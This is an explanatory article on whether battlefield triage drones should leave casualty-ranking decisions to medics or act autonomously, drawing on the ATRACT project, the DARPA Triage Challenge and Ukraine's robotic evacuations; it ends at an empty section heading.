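# Battlefield triage drones: should a medic decide, or the machine?

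## What a triage drone does, and what autonomy means for it

Triage means sorting casualties by urgency when there are more than the available medics can treat at once. A triage drone is an uncrewed aircraft that searches for wounded people, estimates from a distance how badly hurt they are, ranks who should get help first, and reports that ranking or acts on it. It often works alongside ground robots, which can enter buildings and look under vehicles.

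Two efforts lead the field. In Britain, Edge Hill University led ATRACT (A Trustworthy Robotic Autonomous system to support Casualty Triage) from April 2023 to April 2026, with the universities of Loughborough, Brighton and Portsmouth. Its stated aim was a drone that finds casualties, gauges their injuries and keeps monitoring them for a frontline medic and the approaching evacuation crew, within ethical, legal and military medical standards. In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, held the DARPA Triage Challenge, a prize contest in which teams sent drones and ground robots into staged disasters with actors playing the wounded. It ran from 2023 to November 2026, when RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million grand prize.

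Both efforts built machines to assist medics. Triage involves several tasks, and whether a machine should do more than assist may depend on the task.

### How medics sort the wounded

NATO's medical publication *AMedP-1.10* defines triage as covering both treatment and evacuation, with the goal of "medical care of the greatest benefit to the largest number". It also lists the four categories that American forces use. An immediate casualty will probably die without prompt treatment. A delayed casualty has serious wounds but can wait some hours. A minimal casualty has minor wounds and may still be able to walk or fight. An expectant casualty is unlikely to survive with the care available. American forces have no category for the dead, because the dead need neither treatment nor evacuation.

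JSOM's *PJ MED OPS Handbook 8th Ed*, a guide for US Air Force pararescue medics, lists blocked airways, massive bleeding, open chest wounds, burns over 20 to 70 per cent of the body, and head injuries that leave a living patient unconscious in the immediate category. It allows less than 60 seconds for each assessment. A label can change within minutes, and the handbook requires constant reassessment at the point where medics collect casualties. The label also depends on the help available as well as the wound. In peacetime rescue work, every living patient with severe injuries can count as immediate, including some who would be expectant in combat.

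*Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines*, newer guidance from the Pentagon's trauma specialists (JTS/CoTCCC), uses two passes instead of a single four-way sort. On the first, responders give immediate lifesaving care and separate urgent casualties from nonurgent ones. On the second, they sort everyone into urgent, priority and routine according to the need for further treatment and evacuation. These categories correspond roughly to immediate, delayed and minimal. The rule itself puts expectant casualties under routine, but the commentary beneath it lists them as a separate category.

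Bleeding and blocked airways come first because they kill quickly and a responder can often fix them with simple tools. Together they caused 99 per cent of potentially survivable battlefield deaths in earlier conflicts, according to *A model to simulate human cardio-respiratory responses to airway obstruction*. When a casualty has both, American guidance is to treat the airway first unless the blood loss is massive.

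Bleeding is by far the larger problem. A rough calculation from figures in the review *Therapeutic Potential of Mesenchymal Stromal Cell-Derived Extracellular Vesicles* suggests that, of every 1,000 soldiers killed in action, about 870 die before reaching a medical facility. About 210 of those deaths are potentially preventable, and about 190 of the 210 involve haemorrhage. A tourniquet can't help with most of these. *Hemostatic agents for prehospital hemorrhage control* reports that in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2001 and 2011, 67 per cent of potentially survivable bleeding deaths came from wounds to the trunk, 19 per cent from junctions such as the groin and armpit, and 14 per cent from the limbs. (These figures understate what tourniquets achieve, because they exclude the people tourniquets saved.) A casualty bleeding inside the trunk needs blood and a surgeon, so a place on the first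 vehicle out matters at least as much as the medic's treatment.

One phrase for the time pressure is the "golden hour", which the Baltimore surgeon R Adams Cowley introduced in 1975, according to *Comparison of dispatching after motor vehicle accidents*. Cowley held that the first hour after injury largely determines whether a critically injured person lives. *Prehospital Trauma Scene and Transport Times for Pediatric and Adult Patients* describes this claim as anecdotal when he made it, though several later studies link shorter delays to better outcomes. There is less evidence for an hour in particular. *Time Variable Models of Severe Hemorrhagic Shock in Rats* found similar survival across different periods of bleeding and delay, and treats this as evidence against any single golden hour. Results from laboratory rats may not apply to wounded soldiers, but it seems safer to say that earlier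 care is usually better than to say that the 60-minute mark is special. Military planners still need a number. NATO doctrine has a "10-1-2" timeline, which the Netherlands, in a national note to NATO's *AJP 4.10*, interprets as damage control surgery (a short operation to keep the patient alive, with repairs left for later) within one hour of injury, or two at the latest.

In emergency medicine, the "platinum ten minutes" is the longest an ambulance crew should spend at the scene. ATRACT uses the term for the first ten minutes after a soldier is wounded. ATRACT's meaning matters more for a drone, since a soldier can bleed to death before any crew arrives.

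In a hypothetical case, one medic faces 30 casualties spread across a field, six of whom need immediate care. Assessing everyone once, at 60 seconds each, takes half an hour, not counting walking or treatment. If the medic checks them in random order, then on average he or she will find two of the six in the first ten minutes and the last of the six at about the 27th check (6 × 31/7 ≈ 26.6). Real medics do better than random order by asking everyone who can walk to come to them and going first to those who lie still. But they start without knowing where the six are, and a triage drone's basic purpose is to provide that information.

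### From search to action

A triage drone's work runs through six steps, and what comes out of one goes into the next.

A triage drone first searches for people. Its software takes a boundary on a map and a stream of sensor data, usually from colour and thermal cameras and sometimes from radar and microphones. It returns a set of detections, which are patches of image or signal that it classes as a person. *DARPA Triage Challenge*, a set of slides by Pamplin (2026), lists off-the-shelf methods for this, such as programs that recognise human figures and poses in video. There is a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In the first test of the 2026 final, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, teams earned more points for finding a casualty earlier and lost points for reporting one where there was none.

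The software calculates each casualty's coordinates by combining a detection with the aircraft's position and the angle of its camera. This is probably easy when people are well separated and lying still in daylight. DARPA's second-year courses added casualties lying close together and wounded people who walked about. The software can mark one man as two people if the camera catches him twice, or mark two men in a heap as one. In the 30-casualty case, the first error sends the medic looking for a 31st person, and the second hides somebody who may be one of the six.

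Assessment takes in closer images, sound and radar returns, and produces a list of findings. DARPA's second-year scoring shows what such a list contains:

- severe bleeding and respiratory distress, each present or absent
- heart rate to within 3 beats a minute and breathing rate to within 5 breaths
- wounds to the head, torso, arms and legs, with amputations noted for the limbs
- alertness, from the eyes, speech and movement

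For wounds and alertness the machine may also answer "not testable", which is worth having when a casualty lies face down or under rubble.

None of this requires touching the casualty. Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) explains how RoboScout's robot dogs take a pulse. A camera on an arm films the forehead and cheeks, where each heartbeat changes the colour of the skin too slightly for the eye to see. Software converts these changes over time into a spectrum of frequencies and calculates the pulse from it. A 3D camera tracks the chest to measure breathing. One of the dogs also carries a language model and a loudspeaker. Tucker's *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in* (2026) describes a rehearsal in Virginia in which it asked a victim to move her arms. In many systems, the aircraft does less of this work than the word "drone"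 suggests. University of Pennsylvania's *Autonomous Search-and-Triage Robots for the DARPA Triage Challenge* assigns the overhead view to aircraft and leaves measuring vital signs and detecting injuries to ground vehicles.

The software categorises a casualty by turning the findings into a label, one of the four above or something similar. RoboScout's labels appear on a medic's tablet as coloured pins: red for high need, yellow for lower need, black for dead. A machine can't measure a category the way it measures a pulse. In *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026), team leader Derek Paley describes the core software as an inference engine that uses live observations and past cases to deduce health states, including triage status and evacuation priority.

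Ranking casualties is a separate step from categorising them, though the two are easily confused. In the 30-casualty case, six people are labelled immediate, and the medic can treat only one at a time. Ranking uses the labels, the casualties' positions and the available medics, blood and vehicle places to put the casualties in order. In the Virginia rehearsal, people did this step. James Martin, a trauma medic, studied the pins from the sideline, then sent his partner to casualty 22 and went to casualty 1 himself.

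Last, the system acts on the order. It can alert the medic, drop a tourniquet or a bag of blood, or send an evacuation vehicle to a particular spot. The harm from a mistake depends on the action. A medic can ignore an alert, and a vehicle can turn round and lose only some minutes, but if the only bag of blood lands beside the wrong casualty, the one who should have had it can't reach it. The chain then starts again, because casualties' conditions change. DARPA had its actors' simulated condition improve or decline during the run, so a label that was right at minute two could be wrong by minute twelve.

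### Who decides at each step

Engineers described such chains long before triage drones existed. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split automation into four types by function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each type has its own level, from a person doing everything to a machine acting without human input. In between, a machine may suggest one option, carry out its suggestion once a person approves, allow a limited time for a veto, or act first and inform the person afterwards. They wanted designers to choose type and level deliberately, because automating a function changes the human's work as well as reducing it.

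Search and location belong to the first type, assessment to the second, ranking to the third and action to the fourth. Categorising doesn't fit neatly into either the second or the third, because reporting "severe bleeding from the left thigh" is analysis, but labelling a casualty "expectant" already involves a decision about where scarce care will go.

Three terms describe the levels of autonomy that matter for triage. With a medic in the loop, the machine recommends, and a medic decides before anything is done. With a medic on the loop, the machine acts on its own assessment while a medic watches and can stop or correct it. Under full autonomy, the machine assesses, ranks and acts with no medic able to intervene in time. The level can depend on what the medic is doing as well as on the software. If a design allows 20 seconds for a veto, the medic is on the loop only while watching. When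 the medic has both hands in somebody's wound, the same software with the same settings is fully autonomous for those 20 seconds.

The table shows one drone in the 30-casualty case at each of the three settings.

| Step | Medic in the loop | Medic on the loop | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Drone flies its own search pattern | Same | Same |
| Locate | Software pins 30 positions on the medic's tablet | Same | Software stores 30 positions for its own use |
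| Assess | Software lists findings; medic checks them against the images | Software lists findings and uses them at once; medic can correct them | Software uses its findings with no check |
| Categorise | Software proposes labels; medic confirms or changes each one | Software assigns labels; medic can change any of them | Software assigns labels; they stand |
| Rank | Software suggests an order for the six; medic chooses | Software sets the order; medic has a short time to change it | Software sets the order |
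| Act | No supplies drop and no vehicle moves until the medic approves | Drone drops supplies and calls the vehicle unless the medic stops it | Drone drops supplies and directs the vehicle; medic learns afterwards, if at all |

A designer can choose different columns for different steps. A drone could assess casualties without any check, wait for the medic to approve every label, and drop tourniquets on its own unless the medic objects. Joshua Gaus, an engineer on RoboScout, takes much the same view from practice. He says in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that the key is to work out which tasks suit robots and which suit people. He adds that people are good at recognising odd cases, whereas a robot will miss what its training data did not contain. An argument for or against "autonomous triage" is therefore hard to assess unless it is clear which step is meant.

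### Flying alone and deciding alone

The first row of the table is the same in every column, which causes a good deal of confusion. A drone has platform autonomy when it flies, searches and navigates without a pilot. A system has decision autonomy when it decides who gets help first without a human's approval. Either can exist without the other. For example, a small quadcopter that a soldier steers by hand would have no platform autonomy, but it would have a great deal of decision autonomy if its software ranked the casualties and redirected the ambulance without being asked.

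Real systems have so far gone the opposite way. DARPA did not require autonomy in the contest's first year, preferred it in the second and required it in the third. Teams had to pass the 2026 component tests "at full autonomy" to reach the final lanes, where they earned a 15-point bonus if their machines ran in autonomous mode for at least 60 per cent of the scenario. Medics still chose whom to treat, entering the lanes five minutes after the robots with the robots' reports in hand. Infobae reports that RoboScout's operators drove and flew their machines manually for almost 40 per cent of each run. A quarter of the final mark depended on how quickly and accurately the machines gave each casualty an initial triage classification. The contest therefore tested automated classification, but its design never included a machine that ranks casualties and acts without a medic's approval.

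The two kinds of autonomy aren't completely separate. A drone that crosses the 30-casualty field from west to east finds the western casualties first, so the medic hears about them first, even though the software hasn't ranked anyone. If the battery runs out halfway, the eastern casualties don't appear on the tablet.

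## The case for leaving the decision to a medic

ATRACT's full name includes the word "autonomous", and its lead, Ardhendu Behera, described it to Edge Hill University as a "drone-driven autonomous system". But *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, opens with a disclaimer that the system is "not fully autonomous". Both descriptions are true if Behera was referring to the platform's autonomy and the disclaimer refers to decision-making.

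The disclaimer adds that "ultimate legal and ethical judgements are the responsibility of the human operator". *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) takes a stronger position, describing a drone under meaningful human control, "never authorising or executing life-or-death clinical actions autonomously". In its framework, a qualified medical person keeps authority over each casualty's category, treatment and place in the evacuation order.

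Their case for a medic covers only the present kind of triage drone. They expect later drones to have more autonomy, possibly full autonomy, and they leave the ethics of those machines aside. It therefore matters which of the arguments for a medic would still hold for a much better machine.

### How the team built its framework

UK Defence Medicine, part of the Ministry of Defence (MOD), has a stake in ATRACT, so the team took the MOD's five principles for AI as a minimum. Human-centricity means weighing a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life. Responsibility means that identifiable people stay accountable for it. Understanding means that users and outsiders can follow how it reaches its outputs. The other two principles are bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

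These principles cover any military AI, including software that has nothing to do with patients. The team therefore drew on the four standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), respect for autonomy, and justice. *An Ethical Framework for the Design, Development, Implementation, and Assessment of Drones* (Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe, 2020) had already applied these four to healthcare drones and added a fifth, that people should be able to explain what the technology does.

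The checklist doesn't perfectly match the four principles of medical ethics. Its introduction mentions adding two of them, beneficence and justice, to the MOD's list, but the checklist has eight headings because non-maleficence also gets one. Respect for autonomy has no heading. In ordinary medicine it chiefly protects a patient's right to accept or refuse treatment, whereas the ATRACT team mostly interprets it as explainable outputs and oversight by clinicians. That is understandable when the patient may be unconscious, but it replaces the patient's right with a power for the medic. The casualty's wishes barely figure beyond a prompt to consider whether consent plays any part.

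Developers complete the checklist in two stages. The first is a short form with a row for each principle, which they mark yes, partial, no or not applicable. The second is a long questionnaire in which they record what they did and why, so that an auditor can follow their reasoning. The second stage is more useful, since an auditor can learn almost nothing from a tick beside "reliability". The team planned to repeat the exercise at regular intervals, according to the minutes of an AI ethics panel to which Lee presented the project (MOD, 2024). Lee told the University of Brighton that he didn't want ethics "tagged on as an afterthought". One weakness is that the people who build the drone also complete the checklist, although it does require a design that third parties can audit.

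### What the checklist requires of human control

The most basic provision is an override. Medics must be able to reject the system's information, which is easy to arrange with a medic in the loop. However, the framework paper also proposes "non-overridable casualty priority rules". It does so as a defence against impersonation, such as an enemy who clones a commander's voice and orders the drone to fly past the badly wounded. Perhaps these rules would bind only the drone, leaving the medic free to ignore its ranking. But suppose the medic knows that casualty 22 is lying under machine-gun fire and wants the drone to look at casualty 9 first. A rule that blocks a false order could block this one too, and the paper doesn't explain how the drone would tell a sound exception from a malicious one. (Checking the sender's identity, which the authors also recommend, would solve part of the problem.)

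Medics must also be able to "appeal" a result by repeating the triage process and updating the casualty's status. Repeating the process should help if smoke or a bad camera angle caused the error, but it will help much less if the software has learned something false, because it will probably make the same mistake again.

Traceability addresses that kind of mistake. The checklist requires a record of which data and which model or rule produced each recommendation. In a technical paper of May 2026, the ATRACT team did this kind of tracing with heat maps, which showed the parts of each image that most influenced its software. For head injuries, the software relied heavily on a hand raised to the head. For arm injuries, the background partly influenced it. A medic who knew this would not assume that a man too badly hurt to lift his hand had no head wound just because the drone reported none.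 Few medics could study a heat map in the 60 seconds available for a casualty, though, so tracing is likely to be more useful in training and later reviews.

Developers must define the levels of autonomy and "determine if users can toggle between them". The framework paper caps autonomy at Level 3, which it describes as supporting human decisions without taking them over. Adjustable levels would let a medic check everything with two casualties and check less with 30. But they would also let an exhausted medic switch off the checking when it matters most.

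The checklist calls medics "experts-in-the-loop", but developers still have to clarify "how and to what extent" medics fill that role. Much of the document, including the entries on override and autonomy levels, likewise lists tasks for the engineers rather than features the drone already has.

Finally, the drone must have no lethal autonomous weapon mode, which protects the medic's control over what the machine is used for. Cameras that find wounded soldiers can also find healthy ones, and Lee and colleagues worry about a gradual shift from medical support into surveillance or targeting. Banning a weapon mode doesn't prevent surveillance, so the checklist separately has users consider whether the drone could become an intelligence source.

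### Judgement, context and changing conditions

One argument for the medic is that triage requires clinical judgement under uncertainty. A heart rate of 130 may mean that a soldier is bleeding internally or that he has just sprinted for cover. Even when the measurement is right, somebody has to predict how each casualty will fare with and without treatment, and then compare those predictions. Lee and colleagues expect the medic to reason this way, asking what the outcome will be for each casualty and where care should go first.

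The argument that medics should decide because they predict outcomes better is a good one against current software, which may never have been given data from a real wound. But the same reasoning would favor a machine that predicted outcomes better than medics do. Supporters of the argument need evidence about medics as well as about machines.

Medics also have the advantage of understanding the context. The framework paper compares two incidents. Losing five of ten casualties in a fairly safe place might count as poor performance, while saving one of ten under enemy fire could count as success. The right choice depends on facts the drone may not have, such as whether a vehicle can get through or whether the next house is about to come under attack.

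ATRACT combines drone video with heart rate, breathing and posture data from a device strapped to the soldier's chest. Civilians and enemy soldiers won't be wearing one, so the software will have only the video for them. Yet the checklist requires that a badly wounded civilian come before a less seriously wounded allied soldier. A medic would have to notice that the civilian's data is incomplete and allow for it.

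Medics sometimes weigh more than clinical need. Wiggins (2026) describes "reverse triage" for large-scale war, in which casualties who can return to duty soonest go first, on the theory that winning quickly helps the most people. *Military Healthcare Ethics*, a review of the field, finds that "dual loyalty" is still central to its ethical tensions, because a military medic has duties to the patient and to the force that can conflict. A medic may therefore depart from clinical need because of orders. But leaving the decision with medics spreads it among many people who have professional duties of their own. A commander who wanted to change the priorities would have to persuade or order them, and some might refuse, whereas one software update could change every drone overnight.

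Somebody has to revise the triage labels as casualties' conditions change, but this is a weaker argument for the medic than it first appears, because a drone can watch 30 people continuously and a medic can't. The medic is more useful for knowing what has happened since the last assessment. A tourniquet may have stopped the bleeding in one casualty's leg, or the last bag of blood may have gone to someone else. Those facts change the order of treatment even if nobody's vital signs have changed. Software could use them too, but only if somebody entered them, and the medic, who is best placed to do that, is busy treating the wounded.

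When a human decides, a named person must also answer for the decision. Under the checklist, the team maps responsibility from developers to users and settles who answers for errors. Doing this is harder than writing it down, and *Creating an Ethics Framework for an Autonomous Battlefield Medical Triage Drone* (2025), a conference abstract, lists accountability for errors among the significant limitations.

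### Does dignity require a human decision?

Some people would want a medic to decide even if the machine were more accurate. They believe that wounded people have a right to a human decision, and that letting a machine rank them treats them as objects to process.

The strictest argument for leaving the decision to a medic comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment* reports that the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, an expert group, asked in 2021 whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions, whatever the consequences. Making the machines more accurate would not answer the objection that they never should. If that objection applies to medicine, a triage machine would wrong the people it ranked even if it saved more lives than any medic.

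The dignity argument against autonomous weapons probably doesn't apply in full to triage. An autonomous weapon kills somebody who would otherwise have lived, whereas a triage machine distributes help among people whom somebody else has already wounded, and waiting second in a fair queue isn't an insult. If a medic's order would save four of the six immediate casualties in the 30-casualty case and a machine's order would save five, the strict view of dignity requires the fifth to die so that a human can make the choice. It is hard to see whose dignity this respects. Peter Lee himself, writing about autonomous weapons in a Royal Air Force journal, assumes that ethics in war is "comparative", a matter of better and worse choices. On that assumption, dignity has to be weighed against lives and can't be a veto.

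The argument is much stronger for casualties whom the machine labels expectant, because someone who could have lived may die if the label is wrong. There is a good case that a person should look at each of these casualties before others give up on treating him, and should be free to notice something the software has no field for. A human signature alone wouldn't be enough, because the casualty has a claim to attention, and a medic who accepts 30 labels with 30 taps has approved every decision without considering any of the people.

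The checklist's treatment of dignity supports this reading. It raises a concern about casualties "being processed through cameras, sensors, and algorithmic calculations", which happens whether or not a medic makes the final choice. In response, it requires users to respect human dignity and understand the danger of dehumanisation. A human veto alone wouldn't meet that requirement, because it concerns how people treat the wounded.

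Patients' preferences also matter. Lee and colleagues cite research in which patients accept automated decisions for repetitive, mechanical tasks but prefer a human where the decision needs perception and empathy. This research concerns healthcare in general, and a soldier bleeding alone might prefer whichever option arrives first. An army could ask its own soldiers before deployment, but not the civilians or enemy soldiers whom the same drone might assess.

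Dignity seems to require good care, fair ranking and a person's real attention before anyone withholds treatment. It is a much weaker reason for requiring a medic to approve every place in the queue.

### What the project has tested

The checklist sets out what developers should build and document, but it isn't evidence that a medic under fire can use any of it. When Lee presented the project in January 2024, the MOD panel discussed whether the system would help or hinder medics thinking under pressure, how to prevent automation bias, and how to assure the performance of the human and machine as a team. The panel also raised poor communications. A medic in the loop needs a working link to the drone, and if jamming cuts it, the medic gets no recommendations when walking between casualties may be most dangerous.

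A field trial could answer some of these questions. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the time taken to triage, the accuracy of decision support for different wounds, and the operator's workload, with a pass mark for each, but they don't propose what the pass marks should be. It would also be useful to give medics some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many they reject.

Field-testing was one of ATRACT's original aims. But in February 2026, about ten weeks before the project's end date, Lee and colleagues reported that the drone had "not yet reached the testing phase" and promised results in a later paper. They added that nobody would deploy this version.

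The technical paper that followed in May comes closest to a field result. Healthy young cadets wore the chest sensors and acted out six scripted actions beneath a small drone: an arm injury, a head injury, limping, walking and then collapsing, crawling, and running. The best version of the software identified the action correctly 85.7 per cent of the time. Almost every accuracy figure in the paper is a multiple of one seventh (6/7 is 85.7 per cent and 5/7 is 71.4), so the test may have used as few as seven clips. The researchers call the dataset small.

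The score measures how well the system recognises an action, not how well it decides how urgently a person needs help. The paper reports no trial in which medics used the system, questioned its output or overrode it. ATRACT's researchers describe the system as "limited for battlefield use cases at the moment", and they list more sophisticated human supervision and integration with medics among future work.

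## The case for letting the machine decide more

People who want machines to decide more point to battles where no medic is available, either beside the casualty or by radio. Enemy drones may keep medics under cover, the wounded may far outnumber the medics who can still move, and jamming may cut off a remote supervisor. A machine that has to wait for a medic's decision may then do nothing for the wounded.

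This lowers the standard the machine has to meet. Suppose a vehicle with six places reaches the 30 casualties of the earlier example, and nobody knows which six need immediate care. Filling the places at random would put an average of 1.2 of those six on board (6 × 6/30). Software that was right about only half its choices would put three on board. Medics would not accept that accuracy from a colleague, but it is more than twice as good as chance. This comparison holds only if the alternative is a random choice. If the link will be back in ten minutes, the alternative is a medic's choice ten minutes later, which may well save more people.

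Ramiccio (2017) made an early version of this case at the US Naval War College in *The Ethics of Robotic, Autonomous, and Unmanned Systems Technologies in Life-Saving Roles*. He argued that robots could offer "a pathway to survival when no other options exist", and asked readers to imagine people dying because the military was unwilling to use them. He assumed that the machines had already passed every engineering test, which leaves out much of what the two sides disagree about. His examples are also of robots that fetch the wounded or bring them supplies, and justifying a robot that chooses among the wounded takes a further argument.

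### More casualties than medics can watch

*Autonomous Platforms for Casualty Evacuation* (Nichols, 2024), a survey for the US Department of Defense, describes a 2023 US Army war game with more than 21,000 casualties in seven days, or about 3,000 a day. American forces averaged a little over 800 a day in the Second World War. Some medics will themselves be casualties in such a war. Senior medical officers expect that they won't be able to evacuate the wounded within the "golden hour", and they are preparing medics to look after them for a "Golden Day" before evacuation.

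Sorting 3,000 people once, at 60 seconds each, takes 50 hours of medics' time, so five medics could do it in a day if the casualties lay side by side. Keeping the triage labels up to date takes far more time. If each casualty waits a day for evacuation and is reassessed every 15 minutes (an illustrative interval, not an official one), medics must make 288,000 assessments a day. That is 4,800 hours of work, which would take 400 medics working 12-hour shifts, with no time left to treat anyone.

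The numbers are a good reason to let machines monitor the wounded and raise the alarm, but a weaker reason to let them choose who gets the last place on a vehicle. Once the alarm has narrowed that choice to two or three people, a medic who still has a link can make it quickly.

### Why ambulances and helicopters fail in Ukraine

Most of the evidence that medics can't reach the wounded comes from Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* reports that FPV (first-person view) drones, steered through an onboard camera, have created a "kill zone" near the front that effectively keeps ordinary vehicles out. In The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine* (also published in Small Wars Journal, September 2025), Colonel Kostiantyn Humeniuk, chief surgeon of Ukraine's Medical Forces, calls evacuation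 in any kind of armoured vehicle "practically impossible" and the loss of the golden hour his biggest challenge.

NATO guidance suggests flying severe cases to larger hospitals, but surgeons explain in *Management of thoracoabdominal gunshot injuries by using minimally invasive surgery* that Russian missiles would very probably shoot the helicopters down. They instead took keyhole-surgery equipment to field hospitals 20 to 40 km from the front, knowing that Russia often attacks those too.

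Medics also attract fire. "Evacuation teams are big priority targets for Russia," a Ukrainian anaesthesiologist says in *Evacuation of wounded using ground-based robotic complex*, a summary of New York Times reporting. Soldiers wait several days for evacuation. Some die in the trenches, and others lose limbs that faster treatment could have saved. In November 2025, Ukraine's president decorated a medical battalion that had rescued a man 33 days after he was severely wounded, following six failed attempts (President of Ukraine, 2025).

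Drones aren't the only cause of delay. Volunteer clinicians interviewed for *A qualitative assessment of Ukraine's trauma system during the Russian conflict* thought the golden hour was unlikely to be met at the front. They also described overwhelmed and destroyed hospitals and a trauma system that was immature before the invasion, problems that a triage drone can't do much about.

### How robots carry the wounded

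Ukraine has turned to unmanned ground vehicles, low tracked or wheeled robots that carry a casualty, sometimes inside an armoured capsule. The same robots often carry ammunition, as Military Times' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers* (2026) describes, which complicates their legal protection. Maksym Shtrul, who commands a Ukrainian medical company, says in Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* that each rescue takes a team. A specialist plans the route, a medic talks to the wounded soldier and helps him prepare for loading, operators watch the radio link, and engineers stand by in case the robot gets stuck in mud or runs into a fresh bomb crater. Little treatment is possible on the way, so the robot may have to stop near another Ukrainian position if the casualty gets worse.

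Robot evacuation is now regular but still rare. Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, about four times January's total, but Kyiv Independent notes that the vast majority were supply runs. The official monthly totals in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* combine supplies and evacuations. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) separates them for two weeks of December 2025, at the start of the scheme that counts them, and reports 4,300 verified supply missions and about 60 verified evacuations. The Third Army Corps, a heavy user, evacuated more than 600 wounded in a year of over 18,000 missions, according to Kohanets, in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers*. That is roughly one casualty for every 30 missions. Soldiers cited in UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*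 said robots carried out no more than 0.3 per cent of all medical evacuations.

Reports of losses vary widely. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told The Strategist that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to an FPV drone and one to operator error. But an officer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* says that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. Both could be true, since a robot can turn back without being destroyed and some sectors are much more dangerous than others. At the officer's rate, sending four robots would give a 59 per cent chance that at least one arrived (1 − 0.8⁴), assuming that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. That assumption seems optimistic given Shtrul's account. In one of the first big operations, crews used about four robots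 to bring out one man, and on one mission about 15 FPV drones and artillery attacked a single robot.

The units report how many people they moved but don't report how many survived. They earn 70 to 120 points towards new equipment for each casualty whose evacuation is verified, so successes are more likely to be recorded than failures. Even a survival rate would be hard to interpret, because a soldier who has lasted three days in a trench has already survived the period when most bleeding deaths occur. The individual rescues are still good evidence that robots save some people nobody could otherwise reach, including the man who had waited 33 days.

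### Who drives the robots

People still make most of the decisions. Kohanets describes Ukraine's ground robots as remotely operated. The Standard's *How Ukrainian soldiers use robots to evacuate wounded colleagues* reports that one operator steers a robot with a hand-held controller, and that his unit considers the work too delicate for anyone unskilled. It also describes medics who send syringes by drone and explain from a distance how to use them.

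The exceptions are advances in navigation. Soldiers of Ukraine's "Lava" regiment say that one of their robots drove nearly 20 km without an operator. They had first scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model of it. In October 2026 a flying drone called StarGate carried two severely wounded men out of a contested area, one at a time. It got through Russian jamming of satellite navigation thanks to its AI navigation system "and the pilots' skills", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian forces evacuate 2 severely wounded soldiers from battlefield using drone*. In none of these rescues did a machine choose which casualty to fetch.

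The US Army's trials are at an earlier stage. From late April to the end of May 2026, soldiers of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment practised evacuation in Lithuania with UNEX, an electric, amphibious robot built to Ukrainian requirements. TechRadar's *Addressing one of the most dangerous missions in ground combat* reports that the robot can climb obstacles a metre high, and that judges at an earlier Army competition liked how far away its control station could be. The article gives no figures for how well the evacuations went, and suggests that the robot's usefulness may depend on how well it works once an enemy has disrupted communications and navigation.

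All this supports having medics work remotely much more than it supports taking them out of the decision. If anything, the long waits in Ukraine weaken the argument from speed, because a remote medic has plenty of time to decide when a wounded person has to wait until dark for a robot, or wait for days. Ukraine lacks a safe way to move people, and ranking them faster wouldn't provide one.

The rescue of Oleksandr, a soldier of the "Khartiia" brigade, shows how much people can do from a distance. A drone pilot with a thermal camera saw the explosion that wounded him and then saw him move. A second pilot flew a drone with a loudspeaker over to him, and a recorded voice told him to crawl towards the light. The two pilots found him and gave him his first instructions using ordinary quadcopters, without software making any of the decisions. Software might have spotted him sooner, or when no pilot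 was watching.

### DARPA's call for a decision-maker without a supervisor

The clearest official request for more autonomy than this came in March 2022, when DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)*, a notice to researchers, sought "algorithmic decision-makers that can assume human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities" in fields such as combat triage. "Off the loop" means full autonomy. DARPA's reasoning was that military missions involve many rapid decisions, and software could lighten the load on the people who make them. The notice names two settings, small-unit triage in places with few resources and mass-casualty triage.

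DARPA chose triage because it is hard. Experienced medics may rank the same casualties differently, so there is no agreed ranking to score the software against. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) borrows a method from medical imaging. Radiologists disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers compare a program's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw, and call the program comparable to a human if its outline falls within that range. For triage, DARPA planned to show professionals a set of decisions without revealing whether a person or a program had made them, and ask which decision-maker they would delegate to.

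That test measures trust, which an army needs before anyone will use the software, but not how many casualties would live. Experts may disagree about whether a head wound or a chest wound should take priority, but they will agree that missing a severed artery is a mistake. A program could make reasonable-looking choices from a description and still miss the artery in the field.

Matt Turek, the programme manager, said the work would support systems that people could override as well as fully automated ones, according to Defence Connect's *DARPA developing medical response artificial intelligence*. Contractors have since built and tested such software, and Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* still describes human-off-the-loop delegation as a focus of the second phase, which began in April 2025.

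Supporters disagree about why software should be good at this. Michael Pinsky, a critical care professor at the University of Pittsburgh, told Proto (2022) that triage is prediction from past data, which suits machine learning. He cited a tool that uses vital signs to predict which emergency patients will stay stable, and said it was right 80 per cent of the time, better than any human method. Turek expected hard triage decisions to need approaches that don't rely mainly on training data, because those that do can be brittle. His concern seems more relevant to a battlefield, because a drone over a trench has little of the monitoring, records and data from thousands of similar patients that an emergency department has.

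### Swarms, and evacuation with nobody on board

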